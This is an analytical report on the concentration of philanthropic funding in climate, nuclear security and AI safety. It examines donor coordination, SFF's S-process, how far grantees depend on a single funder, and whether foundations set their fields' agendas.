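Hewlett and Packard later commissioned a 64-page case study, co-written by the consultant Gayle Peterson, which found that ClimateWorks had failed to attract other funders and had not listened enough to feedback. Foundations seldom pay for such unflattering accounts of their own projects, which makes this one more credible. The study also shows that staying away is an effective way for outside funders to refuse a shared strategy.

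ClimateWorks then changed its approach. In November 2012 about 20 people from the three founding foundations met at Hewlett and started the Funders Table, an informal group with members from roughly 20 institutions by 2020. Charlotte Pera, then ClimateWorks's president, said the aim was for funders to learn and plan together without all sharing the same vision. Edouard Morena, who has written a book on climate philanthropy, still saw a closed network in which an applicant had to be "validated by everyone". Larry Kramer of Hewlett, a ClimateWorks board member, accepted that the field needed to be broader and said that ClimateWorks was phasing out its grants to long-affiliated groups. Neither side said how often one member funded a group that another had turned down, which would be the most helpful figure here.

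### Advising donors

An adviser recommends grants, but the donor makes the final decision and usually pays the grantee directly. By October 2025, Coefficient Giving was advising more than 20 individual donors who gave significant amounts to AI safety, according to its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). It offers this service to people giving at least $250,000 a year and draws up a list of grants for each donor every quarter or year.

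Coefficient Giving usually prefers advising donors over pooling their money, because policy groups can gain credibility from funders who suit their work, such as conservative funders for a conservative group or Europeans for a group working on European policy. Some grantees also want Good Ventures to provide only a minority of their income, so each extra dollar from someone else can allow Good Ventures to give about a dollar more.

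Good Ventures, like any donor, can reject a recommendation, but Coefficient Giving passes some of the grants Good Ventures declines to other donors, including some for conservative groups working on AI policy. A refusal by Coefficient Giving's own staff is harder to get around, because if they think a proposal is weak, they are unlikely to recommend it to any donor.

New donors who follow a large funder's advice can make funding less concentrated but decisions more concentrated. Suppose donors advised by Coefficient Giving had given AI safety groups another $100 million in 2025, on top of the estimated total of $554 million. Coefficient Giving's own share would have fallen from 72 to 61 per cent, but the share guided by its judgement, including its clients' grants, would have risen to 76 per cent.

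Coefficient Giving hopes that other funders will correct its "blind spots". As an example, it says it was slow to recognise that better AI models had made technical safety research more valuable, and that it was glad the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had already been paying for some of that work. Donors who choose from Coefficient Giving's lists are less likely to catch the next such mistake than donors who do their own research or hire a different adviser. Longview and the Tactical Opportunities Fund both advise donors independently of Coefficient Giving.

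Using several advisers does not help if they all leave out the same grants. Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, made this criticism in *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, a conversation with Austin Chen. He expects new donors from Anthropic to discover that advisers never showed them many grants, either because the grants looked strange or because another funder might object. Habryka gave no specific cases, and he was planning a rival service at the time. But the problem he describes limits donors' power to decide, because they cannot approve grants they never see.

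### Why funders coordinate

Coordination saves work for funders and grantees. Without it, ten funders may each investigate the same group, which has to write ten proposals and ten sets of reports. Nisbet notes that the Energy Foundation's grantees saved time and money by applying to one place.

Joint funding also makes larger campaigns possible. Changing a national law may take lawyers, economists and lobbyists in many places at once, and a foundation might hesitate to pay for one part unless it knows others will cover the rest. The Energy Foundation claims credit for renewable energy mandates in dozens of American states. Other groups and state politicians also worked for those laws, but a joint fund was well suited to a campaign of that size.

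Funders who act together risk all failing at once. ClimateWorks, Hewlett, Packard, the Energy Foundation and Sea Change all made large grants to national environmental organisations and policy groups around the time of the 2009 Copenhagen climate talks and the American cap-and-trade bill of 2009–10. The talks ended without a binding agreement, and the Senate never voted on the bill.

### The nuclear consortium

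The Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, which Carnegie leads, tries to save applicants work while letting each funder decide for itself. The other founding members were Longview, the charity Founders Pledge, the peace organisation PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor. Carnegie promised up to $4 million of the initial $10.2 million, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025).

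Carnegie coordinates a single call for proposals for the consortium. Open Nuclear Network's *PAX sapiens joins new philanthropic consortium to reduce nuclear risks* explains that each funder then reviews the applications and makes its own grant decisions. The consortium rewards agreement, without requiring it, by adding matching money to proposals that several members support.

The consortium's first call drew nearly 500 applications. If each applicant had applied separately to all five founding funders, they would have written almost 2,500 proposals. The consortium awarded $5.44 million to 12 projects, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026).

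That announcement lists the backers of each project, so readers can check whether the members made different choices. Longview supported ten of the projects, Carnegie eight, PAX sapiens five and Founders Pledge one. Four projects went ahead without Carnegie, including a study of nuclear escalation in space by the Foreign Policy Research Institute. Two went ahead without Longview, and Carnegie was the only named backer of one of those. No member had a veto, including the one that organised the consortium.

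The funders probably decided less independently than the list of members suggests. The announcement also credits unnamed "other funders", who are listed on all ten projects that Longview supported and on neither of the other two. The simplest explanation is that some or all of them were following Longview's advice. The two largest backers, Longview and Carnegie, are also linked by Carl Robichaud, who directs Longview's nuclear programme and previously led Carnegie's nuclear grantmaking for more than a decade, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*. Even so, the two agreed on only six of the twelve projects.

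Independent decisions give a project more chances of funding, but they cannot make up for a shortage of money. Most applicants to the consortium's first round got nothing, however many funders read their proposals. Longview reports that the round attracted more than $68 million in promising proposals, and the consortium could pay for about 8 per cent of that.

### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has almost the reverse structure, with one main source of money and many people choosing the grants. Jaan Tallinn was the only funder of its main 2025 round, in which twelve "recommenders" distributed $34.3 million, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Six recommenders worked on a general track, three on AI's effects on fairness, and three on its effects on freedom.

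The "S" stands for simulation. Each recommender first gives every application a marginal value function, an estimate of how much good the next dollar would do, which usually falls as the project gets more money. An algorithm then simulates the recommenders taking turns, each giving a small sum to the project where they think it would do the most good at that point. The recommenders vote on which applications to discuss, revise their estimates and rerun the simulation until the last meeting ends. Tallinn sets similar functions for the recommenders themselves, which determine how much money each of them directs, and he can also adjust the final grants (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023).

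As a small example, suppose two recommenders, Ana and Ben, can each give away $100,000 in steps of $50,000. They value the first and second payments to three projects like this:

| Project | Ana, first payment | Ana, second payment | Ben, first payment | Ben, second payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research lab | 10 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Training course | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Legal clinic | 0 | 0 | 9 | 4 |

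Ana first gives $50,000 to the lab, and Ben gives $50,000 to the clinic. Ana then gives $50,000 to the course, which she values at 7, because she values a second payment to the lab at 6. Ben would give his remaining money to the lab if it had none, because he values its first payment at 5. But Ana has already made that payment and he values the next one at only 3, so he gives the clinic another $50,000, which he values at 4. The lab and the course end up with $50,000 each and the clinic with $100,000. Ben sees no value in the course and Ana sees none in the clinic, but neither can stop the other. If both had to agree, only the lab would receive money.

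SFF says it designed the process to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about, and the 2025 results fit that description. More than a third of the grants had support from only one of the three tracks, not counting a simulated recommender that averaged everyone's scores. That share somewhat overstates the disagreement, because recommenders may skip a project that a colleague has already funded, as Ben did with the lab. SFF's asterisks, which show that a recommender has publicly disowned a grant, are clearer evidence. Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, had two asterisks and still received a recommendation of $667,000.

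Rejected applicants can also try again with different judges. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, received $71,000 from the general track in 2024, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). In 2025, when all the recommenders named for that track were new, it received $1.53 million. The group had published a widely read forecast in between, so the new judges were probably not the only reason for the increase.

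Tallinn supplied all the money in 2025, so the HHI by funder was 10,000. Recommenders on the general track directed $15 million of it, those on the freedom track $14 million and those on the fairness track $1.8 million. The simulated average accounted for $3.6 million. Counting each of these four as one decision-maker gives an HHI of about 3,700, and counting the recommenders individually would lower it further.

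These figures describe which recommenders chose the grants, but Tallinn could overrule any of their choices. He also influenced how much each recommender had to spend. SFF had expected the freedom track to direct $2 million to $4 million. The final sum was much larger, probably at least partly because of how much he chose to defer to its recommenders.

Other people control who gets into the process. To be sure of consideration, an applicant first needs a "speculation grant", a quick payment that someone chosen by Tallinn or an SFF adviser must approve. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says that more than 95 per cent of the applications recommenders evaluated in past rounds had one. Habryka, who helped build the S-process, told Chen that SFF's organisers had recently blocked these grants for all advocacy organisations, affecting about 25 groups. He roughly estimated that this held up between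 $3 million and $10 million.

Habryka has since launched a platform that lets several funders use similar software together. Its funders see the same applications and can follow any evaluator they trust, but none can block another's grant. When two of them want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets (Habryka 2026, *Lightcone Commons*). The provisional list for the first round included $10 million from Tallinn, if others matched it, and about $5 million from Dustin Moskovitz. With those budgets, if both wanted a project to receive $90,000, Tallinn would pay $60,000 and Moskovitz $30,000. If only Tallinn wanted it to receive $120,000, he would pay the extra $30,000 himself.

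Moskovitz's $5 million is about 1 per cent of what Coefficient Giving gave to AI safety in 2025, but it lets groups get his money without first persuading Coefficient Giving's staff. However, the platform's first evaluators include Nate Soares and Zvi Mowshowitz, who were both SFF recommenders in 2025. Mowshowitz writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that he has taken part in SFF's process four times. A group that fails to convince him at SFF may therefore have to try again to convince him on the new platform, although he cannot veto its grant in either place.

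## Dependence: how much a grantee relies on one funder

*Dependence* is the share of a grantee's income that comes from one funder, together with how hard that funder would be to replace. A grantee can apply to several independent funders and still get nearly all of its money from one. A practical test of replaceability is whether any other donor could supply more than half of the grantee's income.

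The idea comes from resource dependence theory, which the organisation theorists Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). They argued that organisations come under the influence of whoever controls the resources they need. That influence is greater when the resource is more important, when the supplier has more discretion over who gets it and how they use it, and when there are fewer other suppliers. A group that gets 80 per cent of its income from one of fifty similar foundations may therefore be less dependent than one that gets 40 per cent from the only foundation interested in its subject.

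### A minimum for AI safety

Few grantees publish how much each funder gives them, but when one funder supplies more than half of a field's money, many grantees in that field must rely on it. Early estimates in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of grantmakers, put Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants at about $400 million and those of seven other funders at $154 million.

Suppose AI safety groups had no income besides grants from Coefficient Giving and the other funders. A group that got half or less of its money from Coefficient Giving must then have received at least as much from the other funders. Those funders had only $154 million, so at most $154 million of Coefficient Giving's money could have gone to such groups. At least $246 million, or 62 per cent of its grants, must have gone to groups that relied on it for most of their income.

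The true figure would be that low only if the other funders gave all their money to groups that Coefficient Giving also funded, and matched its grants exactly. If they gave $54 million to groups that Coefficient Giving did not fund, the minimum would rise to $300 million.

If a funder provides a share *s* of all the money in its field, at least 2 − 1/*s* of the money it gives must go to groups that get more than half their funding from it. At a share of 60 per cent, that minimum is a third. At 50 per cent it is zero, and below that the formula is uninformative.

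AI safety groups have other income, and each dollar of it can lower the minimum by up to a dollar. The November update, Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), describes several sources that it leaves out of its main table. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, granted about $7 million in 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute has a pooled fund of more than £27 million, whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Even if all of that money had gone to Coefficient Giving's most dependent grantees in 2025, the minimum would still have been about $200 million.

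The result also depends on what counts as a grantee. Coefficient Giving has supported work at Stanford, Georgetown and RAND. Its grants are a small share of each institution's income, but they might provide most of the income of a lab or research centre inside one of them. Some of the 2025 grants also cover several years, so the minimum measures money promised that year rather than grantees' income that year.

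The minimum should fall in 2026, when Manifund expects Coefficient Giving to give about $1 billion and the other listed funders about $850 million in total. On those figures, at least $150 million, or 15 per cent of Coefficient Giving's money, would go to groups that rely on it for most of their income. But $250 million of the other funders' total is an estimate for the OpenAI Foundation, which had not published a list of its AI resilience grants by November. Without that money, the minimum would be about $400 million, or 40 per cent.

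### Uneven dependence in nuclear security and climate

No such minimum applies to MacArthur, whose share of nuclear security philanthropy was 32 or 45 per cent, depending on the estimate. At 32 per cent, other donors gave enough in principle to keep MacArthur below a third of every grantee's income, but they did not spread their money that evenly. Toma mapped nuclear grants made between 2014 and 2020 and found that MacArthur gave substantial support to some of the largest organisations in the field and also funded a number of groups with few other major funders.

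MacArthur's grants could therefore matter much more to some recipients than to others. Its main nuclear programme had given $104 million to 87 organisations since 2014, according to the Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*. That averages about $1.2 million each, or roughly $170,000 a year if spread over seven years. This would be a small part of a large think tank's budget, but more than half the budget of a group that spends $300,000 a year.

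The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a research and education group in Washington, fell between those extremes. Tierney (2021), in *‘A big blow’*, reported that the Center's largest grant was $335,000 a year from MacArthur, towards a budget of around $1.2 million. That is about 28 per cent. Tierney was appealing to supporters for donations and had reason to stress how much MacArthur mattered, but by these figures the group got most of its money elsewhere.

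A small grant to a group with no other funder can create more dependence than a large grant to a group with several. Toma warned that a funder sometimes keeps a group on "philanthropic life-support" for years, providing its only funding but not enough for it to fulfil its potential. She attributed this partly to inertia, ego and relationships with the experts who work there.

Climate had no dominant funder in the years Nisbet studied, but some of its organisations were still highly dependent on one funder. Packard supplied about 70 per cent of what seven foundations gave ClimateWorks from 2011 to 2015. Its grants made up 46 per cent of ClimateWorks's total income, which Gunther estimated at about $130 million a year. The lower figure assumes that income was steady, which is doubtful. Both figures are far higher than Packard's share of funding in Nisbet's sample as a whole, which was at least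 12 per cent once regrants are traced.

### Three AI safety grantees

Epoch AI is unusual in publishing its larger donations with dates and amounts. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists about $47.8 million from Coefficient Giving between June 2022 and October 2026. Other donations with stated amounts come to about $2.2 million, so Coefficient Giving provided 96 per cent of the total. Its share is still 93 per cent if all donations from October 2026, the month of its latest grant, are excluded.

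Those percentages overstate Epoch's dependence somewhat, because the list omits donations below $70,000 and gives no amount for a grant from Schmidt Sciences. Epoch also earns money from contracts with AI companies, investment firms and governments. It does not publish its total contract income, but says most of its funding comes from grants and donations. If that was true for the whole period, Coefficient Giving supplied at least about 48 per cent of Epoch's income, and possibly much more.

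FAR.AI, a research group that studies weaknesses in AI systems, shows why a long list of funders can be misleading. In January 2026 it announced more than $30 million in commitments from a "diverse group" of organisations. It named five principal supporters but not how much each gave (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026)). Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI* reproduces Coefficient Giving's grant record, which shows a three-year grant of $28.7 million in September 2025. If the announcement includes that whole grant, Coefficient Giving probably provided more than four-fifths of the money, since its share would be 82 per cent even if the total was as high as $35 million.

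The training organisation BlueDot Impact seems to have a broader funding base. According to Manifund, its chief executive said in September 2026 that it had raised $71 million in total. Coefficient Giving's three-year general support grant of $25.6 million, made in 2025, is 36 per cent of that. Coefficient Giving's share is higher if the total includes its other grants to BlueDot.

| Grantee | Main funder | Share | Money counted |
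|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation | MacArthur | 28% | Annual budget, 2021 |
| ClimateWorks | Packard | About 46–70% | Estimated income or grants from seven foundations, 2011–2015 |
| Epoch AI | Coefficient Giving | 96% | Larger donations with published amounts, 2022–2026 |
| FAR.AI | Coefficient Giving | Probably over 80% | Commitments made in 2025 |
| BlueDot Impact | Coefficient Giving | At least 36% | All money raised by September 2026 |

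Figures were easiest to find for these five organisations, so they may not be typical of their fields. The AI safety groups are also large grantees, and a large budget is harder to divide among small funders.

### Who could take over

Epoch AI lists a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Another donor would have to give more than $11 million a year to become the majority funder of a group with an annual budget of that size. Of the other funders in Manifund's table, only Longview, SFF, Macroscopic Ventures and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gave that much to all their AI safety grantees combined in 2025. The Tactical Opportunities Fund would have had to give about three-quarters of its money to that one group.

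Grantees have more potential funders in 2026, but some are hard to approach. The Astralis Foundation, which pools money from more than a dozen donors, plans to give around $100 million, but it doesn't take unsolicited requests and concentrates on Europe and Asia. Macroscopic doesn't respond to most proposals, and the OpenAI Foundation has no application route for AI safety work. A funder's budget therefore gives only an upper limit on how many grantees it could take on.

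Replacing MacArthur at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation would have taken much less money. A majority funder would have needed to give just over $600,000 a year, about 8 per cent of what Carnegie planned to spend on nuclear grants in 2020. To give one group that much, Carnegie would have had to cut other grants or increase its budget, and it could not have done the same for most of MacArthur's grantees.

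Two funders may also draw on the same fortune. Dustin Moskovitz joined Jaan Tallinn as a funder of SFF's main 2026 round and was due to pay $29 million of the $63 million recommended, or 46 per cent. Suppose a group gets half its income from SFF and half from Coefficient Giving, and Good Ventures pays for all of the Coefficient Giving half. If Moskovitz also pays 46 per cent of the SFF grant, about 73 per cent of the group's income comes from him and his wife, Cari Tuna. Different people decide the two grants, so a refusal by one funder need not affect the other. But the group is more exposed to a change in the couple's finances or interests than its accounts would show.

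Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion to all causes in 2025, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). A group funded by one of those donors may depend on Coefficient Giving's advice without depending on Good Ventures's money.

### Capping one funder's share

Many of Coefficient Giving's top grantees want no single funder to provide half or more of their income. Under such a cap, the most the main funder can give depends on how much the grantee raises elsewhere.

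If *F* is the main funder's grant, *O* is the grantee's other income and *c* is the cap on the main funder's share of the grantee's total income, then *F* can be at most *c*(*F* + *O*). Rearranging gives a maximum grant of *O* × *c*/(1 − *c*). With a 50 per cent cap, the main funder can give up to one dollar for each dollar of other income. With a 40 per cent cap, it can give up to 0.4/0.6 of a dollar, or about 67 cents.

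Suppose a group wants to spend $5 million and has raised $1.5 million from others. If it caps its main funder's share at 50 per cent of its budget, it can accept another $1.5 million from that funder and spend $3 million. With a 40 per cent cap, it can accept $1 million and spend $2.5 million. If the main funder was willing to cover the whole gap, the group gives up $2 million of work under the first cap, or $2.5 million under the second, to limit its dependence.

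An outside donation increases the main funder's grant only if the cap is what limits that grant. If the funder already gives less than the cap allows, or has no more money for the group, the donation doesn't increase the grant. Coefficient Giving has occasionally reduced that uncertainty by offering formal one-to-one matches to encourage grantees to find other donors.

In an article meant to attract outside donors, it estimates that the grants it suggests to them are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures's marginal AI safety grants. One reason it gives is the unlocked money.

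A cap makes a grantee rely less on its main funder, but it also makes smaller donors more important. A group at a 50 per cent cap that loses $100,000 from an outside donor must give up another $100,000 from its main funder or break its own rule.

Many groups can keep to such a cap at the same time only if other funders give enough money. If every AI safety group had applied a 50 per cent cap in 2025 and had no income beyond the listed funders, Coefficient Giving could have placed at most $154 million of its $400 million. With a 40 per cent cap, the limit would have been about $103 million. Groups that keep their own dependence low therefore leave less money from other funders for grantees trying to do the same.

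## Agenda-setting in climate: steering a field or choosing within it

*Agenda-setting* is a funder's causal effect on which problems and solutions a field works on. A group that gets most of its money from one funder has good reason to work on that funder's priorities, but it may have had the same priorities before it was funded. Measuring agenda-setting requires comparing the field with what it would have become without the funder, which nobody can observe.

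A foundation's priorities may match its grantees' work for three reasons. The foundation may have steered grantees into work they would not otherwise have done. It may have selected grantees already doing that work. Or both may have responded to a common cause, such as an election, a hurricane or a fall in the price of solar panels.

Selection can change a field even if no group changes its plans. Suppose climate groups spend $10 million a year, $2 million of it on solar power, and a new foundation gives another $10 million a year to the solar groups. Solar's share of the field's spending rises from 20 to 60 per cent. The foundation caused that rise if the solar groups could not have raised the money elsewhere, but it had no effect if other donors would have given them the same amount anyway.

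The three explanations predict different things:

| Explanation | Grantees' work before the grant | Similar groups the funder does not pay | If the funder changes its priorities for internal reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Differs from the funder's priorities | Carry on as before | Grantees follow |
| Selection | Already matches the funder's priorities | Carry on as before | Grantees keep their work and look for other money |
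| Common cause | Changes at about the same time as the funder's priorities | Change in the same way | Grantees do not follow |

The most convincing study would compare groups that narrowly won a grant with groups that narrowly missed one, to see whether the winners' work moved towards the funder's priorities. Another test would be to study foundations where a new president rewrites the strategy, because that change may have little to do with events in the field. Grant databases allow only weaker versions of these tests, because they record what foundations paid for but not what the grantees had planned to do.

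### Carbon pricing before 2010

Climate is the best documented of the three fields. Nisbet argues that foundations there "actively shaped common ways of thinking". Between 2008 and 2011, the funders behind the *Design to Win* plan mostly supported carbon pricing, renewable energy, an international climate agreement and the closure of coal plants. They gave little to nuclear power, adaptation to a warmer climate, or carbon capture and storage. They also preferred "insider" groups, which negotiate with officials and companies, to "outsider" groups, which organise the public. They made large grants to two national environmental groups, the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Environmental Defense Fund, and to a centrist think tank, the Bipartisan Policy Center.

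The timing suggests that *Design to Win* strengthened an existing agenda. *Funders Challenge Climate Change* (2008), a special issue of an environmental grantmakers' association's *EGA Journal*, describes a funders' working group that dated from 2002. Its members had put $120 million into climate and energy by 2006, the year before *Design to Win* appeared. They wanted a national climate policy with a mandatory cap on emissions by 2010. Ten eastern states were already pursuing cap-and-trade, under which a government limits total emissions and companies trade permits to emit.

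However, foundations had helped create some of the groups they later selected. According to Delfin and Tang's *Elitism, Pluralism, or Resource Dependency* (2005), EDF and NRDC began as environmental law firms that relied heavily on foundation money. MacArthur money created the World Resources Institute, and Pew started the National Environmental Trust. A foundation that only picked established insider groups in 2008 was therefore choosing from a field other foundations had shaped decades earlier.

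In the late 2000s, funders united behind what Gunther calls a "well-funded, tightly managed campaign" for a national cap-and-trade law. The bill failed in 2010, and Nisbet sorts the criticism that followed into four groups.

Some critics, including the political scientist Theda Skocpol, thought funders had relied too much on deals with industry and spent too little on organising the public. Conservative groups had organised well, and libertarian-leaning foundations had given them and free-market think tanks more than $550 million during the 2000s to oppose most regulation, including climate laws. Tea Party activists then helped push several swing-state senators to drop their support for the bill. Other critics of the insider strategy wanted more money for groups representing minority communities.

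Other critics objected to the choice of technologies. They doubted that renewables alone could replace fossil fuels, and wanted more government investment in nuclear power, carbon capture and natural gas. Leaving out nuclear power and carbon capture also made a political compromise harder, because many conservatives liked both. Still others said funders had neglected adaptation, which some climate advocates had treated as a distraction from cutting emissions. The last group objected to central planning itself and urged foundations to spread their funding over more organisations and strategies.

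Some of this advice conflicts. A mass movement for climate justice and a bargain with conservatives over nuclear power would need different allies, and probably different grantees. All four criticisms also assume that other grants would have produced a different campaign. That is plausible for small groups that could not have existed without the money, but less certain for EDF, which might have sought deals with industry whoever funded it.

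### After the bill failed

Nisbet's database of grants from 19 foundations, which covers 2011 to 2015, shows what funders did next.

| Main purpose of grants, 2011–2015 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Communication, media and mobilisation | $151.5 million | 27% |
| Renewable energy and energy efficiency | $140.3 million | 25% |
| Other policies to cut emissions or adapt | $91.4 million | 16% |
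| Land use, farming and ecosystems | $72.6 million | 13% |
| Limiting fossil fuels | $69.4 million | 12% |
| Public transport and clean vehicles | $21.0 million | 4% |
| Other low-carbon energy technologies | $10.5 million | 2% |

About $8.4 million of the last category went to making natural gas cleaner and safer. Carbon capture received $1.3 million, or 0.2 per cent of all the funding. No grant promoted nuclear power, and the Park Foundation gave $175,000 to groups opposing it.

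Nisbet also writes that 20 organisations received more than half of the money. His table gives them $230.4 million of $556.7 million, or 41 per cent, which is still a large share for 20 groups but not a majority. He does not explain the difference. He may have left the Energy Foundation's $95.8 million out of the total, which would raise the share to almost exactly 50 per cent. He could also have confused the figure with the top four funders' 52 per cent, or carried it over from his earlier study, in which 25 groups did receive more than half.

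Carbon pricing is the clearest case in which funders and grantees had the same reason to change course. It had been the central policy of the previous campaign, but a Republican Congress was not going to pass it. Only four grants, worth about $740,000 in all, promoted a carbon tax or cap-and-trade, and research on carbon pricing received another $700,000. Together that is about a quarter of 1 per cent of the money. NRDC turned to federal rules on power-plant emissions, and MacArthur gave it $3 million for that work. The grant fits NRDC's change of direction, but the election could explain both.

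Adaptation is harder to interpret. The foundations gave $52 million for greener cities and regional economies, local adaptation, and fairness for low-income and minority communities. Kresge alone provided about $33 million, nearly two-thirds of this, although it gave only 12 per cent of the money in the whole database. A funder with a modest share of a field can therefore provide most of the money for one topic. Kresge was also one of the *Design to Win* funders, so the joint plan had not stopped it from funding work that the plan's supporters had neglected. But much of the local adaptation money went to parts of the East Coast that Hurricane Sandy had hit, and the storm would have increased interest there anyway.

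Public mobilisation is a more plausible case of steering. Foundations responded to critics by giving $23.3 million to organise people on climate change, but more than three-quarters of it came from MacArthur and Hewlett and went to large national organisations. MacArthur gave the Nature Conservancy, a land-conservation group, $10 million to mobilise voters, and Hewlett gave $8 million to the Partnership Project, which coordinates big environmental groups. The grant records do not show whether MacArthur steered the Conservancy into this work by offering to pay for it or selected a campaign the Conservancy had proposed.

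Hewlett seems to have chosen groups with different positions on natural gas, which a funder trying to impose one view would be unlikely to do. Hewlett and another foundation gave EDF a combined $5.2 million to make gas production cleaner, which EDF pursued partly through research with gas companies. Hewlett also gave $1.5 million to campaigns to restrict or ban fracking, the drilling method behind the American gas boom.

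Activists also made some causes prominent with little help from these foundations. Campaigns to persuade universities, churches and other institutions to sell their fossil-fuel shares received $1.3 million, nearly all of it from the Wallace Global Fund. The fight against the Keystone XL oil pipeline, which drew tens of thousands of protesters, received $155,000. Some support may have come from broader grants, individuals or foundations outside the sample. Even so, activists do not seem to have needed large grants from the main funders to put either issue on the field's agenda.

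### Whether funders lead or follow

The evidence that foundations spread their money more widely than critics claim comes mainly from Francisco Delfin and Shui-Yan Tang, who classified 1,118 environmental grants, worth $266 million, that 20 California foundations made in 2000. Well-known national organisations such as EDF and the Sierra Club, which critics had said foundations favoured, received only 11 per cent of the grants. Their average grant was larger than other groups', but the difference was not statistically significant. The foundations tended to give local grants to local groups and national grants to national ones, a pattern Delfin and Tang (2007) later presented in a journal article.

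Their sample is better evidence about environmental funding as a whole than about climate funding, because Packard gave more than two-thirds of the money and focused on land and oceans. In the small category that covered air pollution and climate, the national organisations received 45 per cent of the money, compared with 17 per cent overall. The grants were also made seven years before *Design to Win*, so they cannot show whether that plan narrowed the field.

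Counting recipients does not measure steering either, because a foundation can fund many kinds of group and influence all of them. Delfin and Tang surveyed grantees about this, and 117 replied. Most said that foundation money had helped their finances and programme strategy most, though it had some negative effects on leadership. The researchers took this as evidence that grants build groups up more than they co-opt them. But a benefit to "program strategy" could include a change that the funder suggested, and a group may not know what it would have done without the grant.

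Some people agree with Nisbet that climate funding was too narrow but doubt that foundations were the cause. In Inside Philanthropy's *A Bigger Tent*, the donor Rachel Pritzker and Ted Nordhaus, co-founder of the pro-nuclear think tank the Breakthrough Institute, argue that big environmental groups and their individual supporters set the agenda and foundations follow. NRDC got only 16 per cent of its 2017 revenue from foundations and EDF got 28 per cent. Both raised most of the rest from members and other individuals, so they could presumably have kept going without any one foundation.

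These figures make it unlikely that a foundation controlled either group's overall direction. Foundations could more easily have influenced particular projects, because nearly all of their money was restricted. A foundation that pays for 16 per cent of a group's work can decide much of how that money is spent. Smaller groups were probably more exposed to this influence, since grantees in the California survey got an average of 40 per cent of their budgets from foundations.

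Jonathan Pershing, who ran Hewlett's environment programme, responded to Nisbet's study by pointing to what climate philanthropy had helped to achieve. Pritzker and Nordhaus list the Paris climate agreement, the decline of American coal and the falling cost of wind and solar power. This response defends the agenda's results but does not answer the charge that funders set the agenda. If anything, giving foundations part of the credit for these results means accepting that their choices mattered.

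Nisbet made a stronger claim in *Climate Philanthropy and the Four Billion (Dollars, That Is)*, a 2019 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, predicting that philanthropists would probably overtake national governments in their ability to define the climate agenda. Jorgen Thomsen, who directed MacArthur's climate grants, replied in the same publication's *Climate Philanthropy* that foundation staff might wish they had that much influence. He cited a study finding that fossil-fuel producers, airlines and utilities had outspent environmental groups and their allies ten to one on lobbying over climate bills. In the same exchange, Pritzker noted that the Green New Deal had become prominent without money from big philanthropy.

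Congress also acted on technologies that the large foundations had largely ignored. Axios' *Foundations wary of carbon capture and nukes in climate fight* mentions that Congress passed two bipartisan bills to encourage nuclear innovation and expanded tax credits for carbon capture. Foundations can evidently shape what climate groups work on without controlling what legislators do, and there is much better evidence for their influence on climate groups than for their influence on legislators.

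### The nuclear power gap

Nuclear plants were America's largest source of zero-carbon electricity, yet none of the 2,502 grants in the database promoted them. *Philanthropy, groupthink, and climate change* (Gunther 2018) quotes Nisbet as calling this a "very strong, long-standing technology bias towards renewables and efficiency". Nisbet's own views are broadly similar to the Breakthrough Institute's, and Inside Philanthropy's *Skewed Priorities* points out that the Nathan Cummings Foundation, which helped pay for his study, had given the institute millions of dollars. He says his sponsors had no influence on the work. His sympathies are more likely to have affected which gaps he emphasised than the totals.

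Nisbet's search terms included "nuclear" and "carbon capture", so a poor search does not explain the zero. But he classified each grant by its main purpose, so a broader grant could have paid for some nuclear work. The most obvious example is the Clean Air Task Force, which received $8.5 million. Founders Pledge's *Three simple reasons why we think pro-nuclear climate philanthropy should triple* estimates that the Task Force recently spent 10 to 25 per cent of its American effort on advanced nuclear power. If it did the same in 2011–2015, between $0.9 million and $2.1 million of its grants supported nuclear work, which is still at most 0.4 per cent of the total.

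Concentration is a weak explanation for the lack of grants promoting nuclear power. No funder in the sample gave more than 17 per cent of the money on the main count, so none could have kept nuclear power off the agenda alone. The eight *Design to Win* funders gave 61 per cent and might have done so together. But the other 11 foundations, which gave about $216 million, did not promote nuclear power either. If each of them had independently had a one-in-five chance of making such a grant, there would have been only a 9 per cent chance that none did. They were not a random sample, because Nisbet chose several for their campaigns against fossil fuels or their focus on local projects. Still, they were free to ignore the joint plan, and they made the same choice on nuclear power as its supporters did.

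Funding for carbon capture is further evidence that the plan did not dictate the grants. *Design to Win* recommended capturing and storing unavoidable emissions, according to EGA Journal. Its funders then gave the technology very little, most of it from Hewlett, so something other than the written strategy was narrowing their choices.

Matt Baker, a programme officer at Hewlett, explained this in an interview recorded in GiveWell's notes, *A conversation with Matt Baker on August 8, 2013* (2013). He said that the environmental movement had worked on energy before it worked on climate, and had preferred renewables to nuclear power. It kept that preference even though climate change had strengthened the case for other low-carbon sources. Large foundations had shown little interest in nuclear power or carbon capture, and Baker was trying to change that. Hewlett made no grant promoting nuclear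 power in the period Nisbet studied, but from 2016 it gave $850,000 to the Energy Innovation Reform Project for work that included advanced nuclear power and carbon capture.

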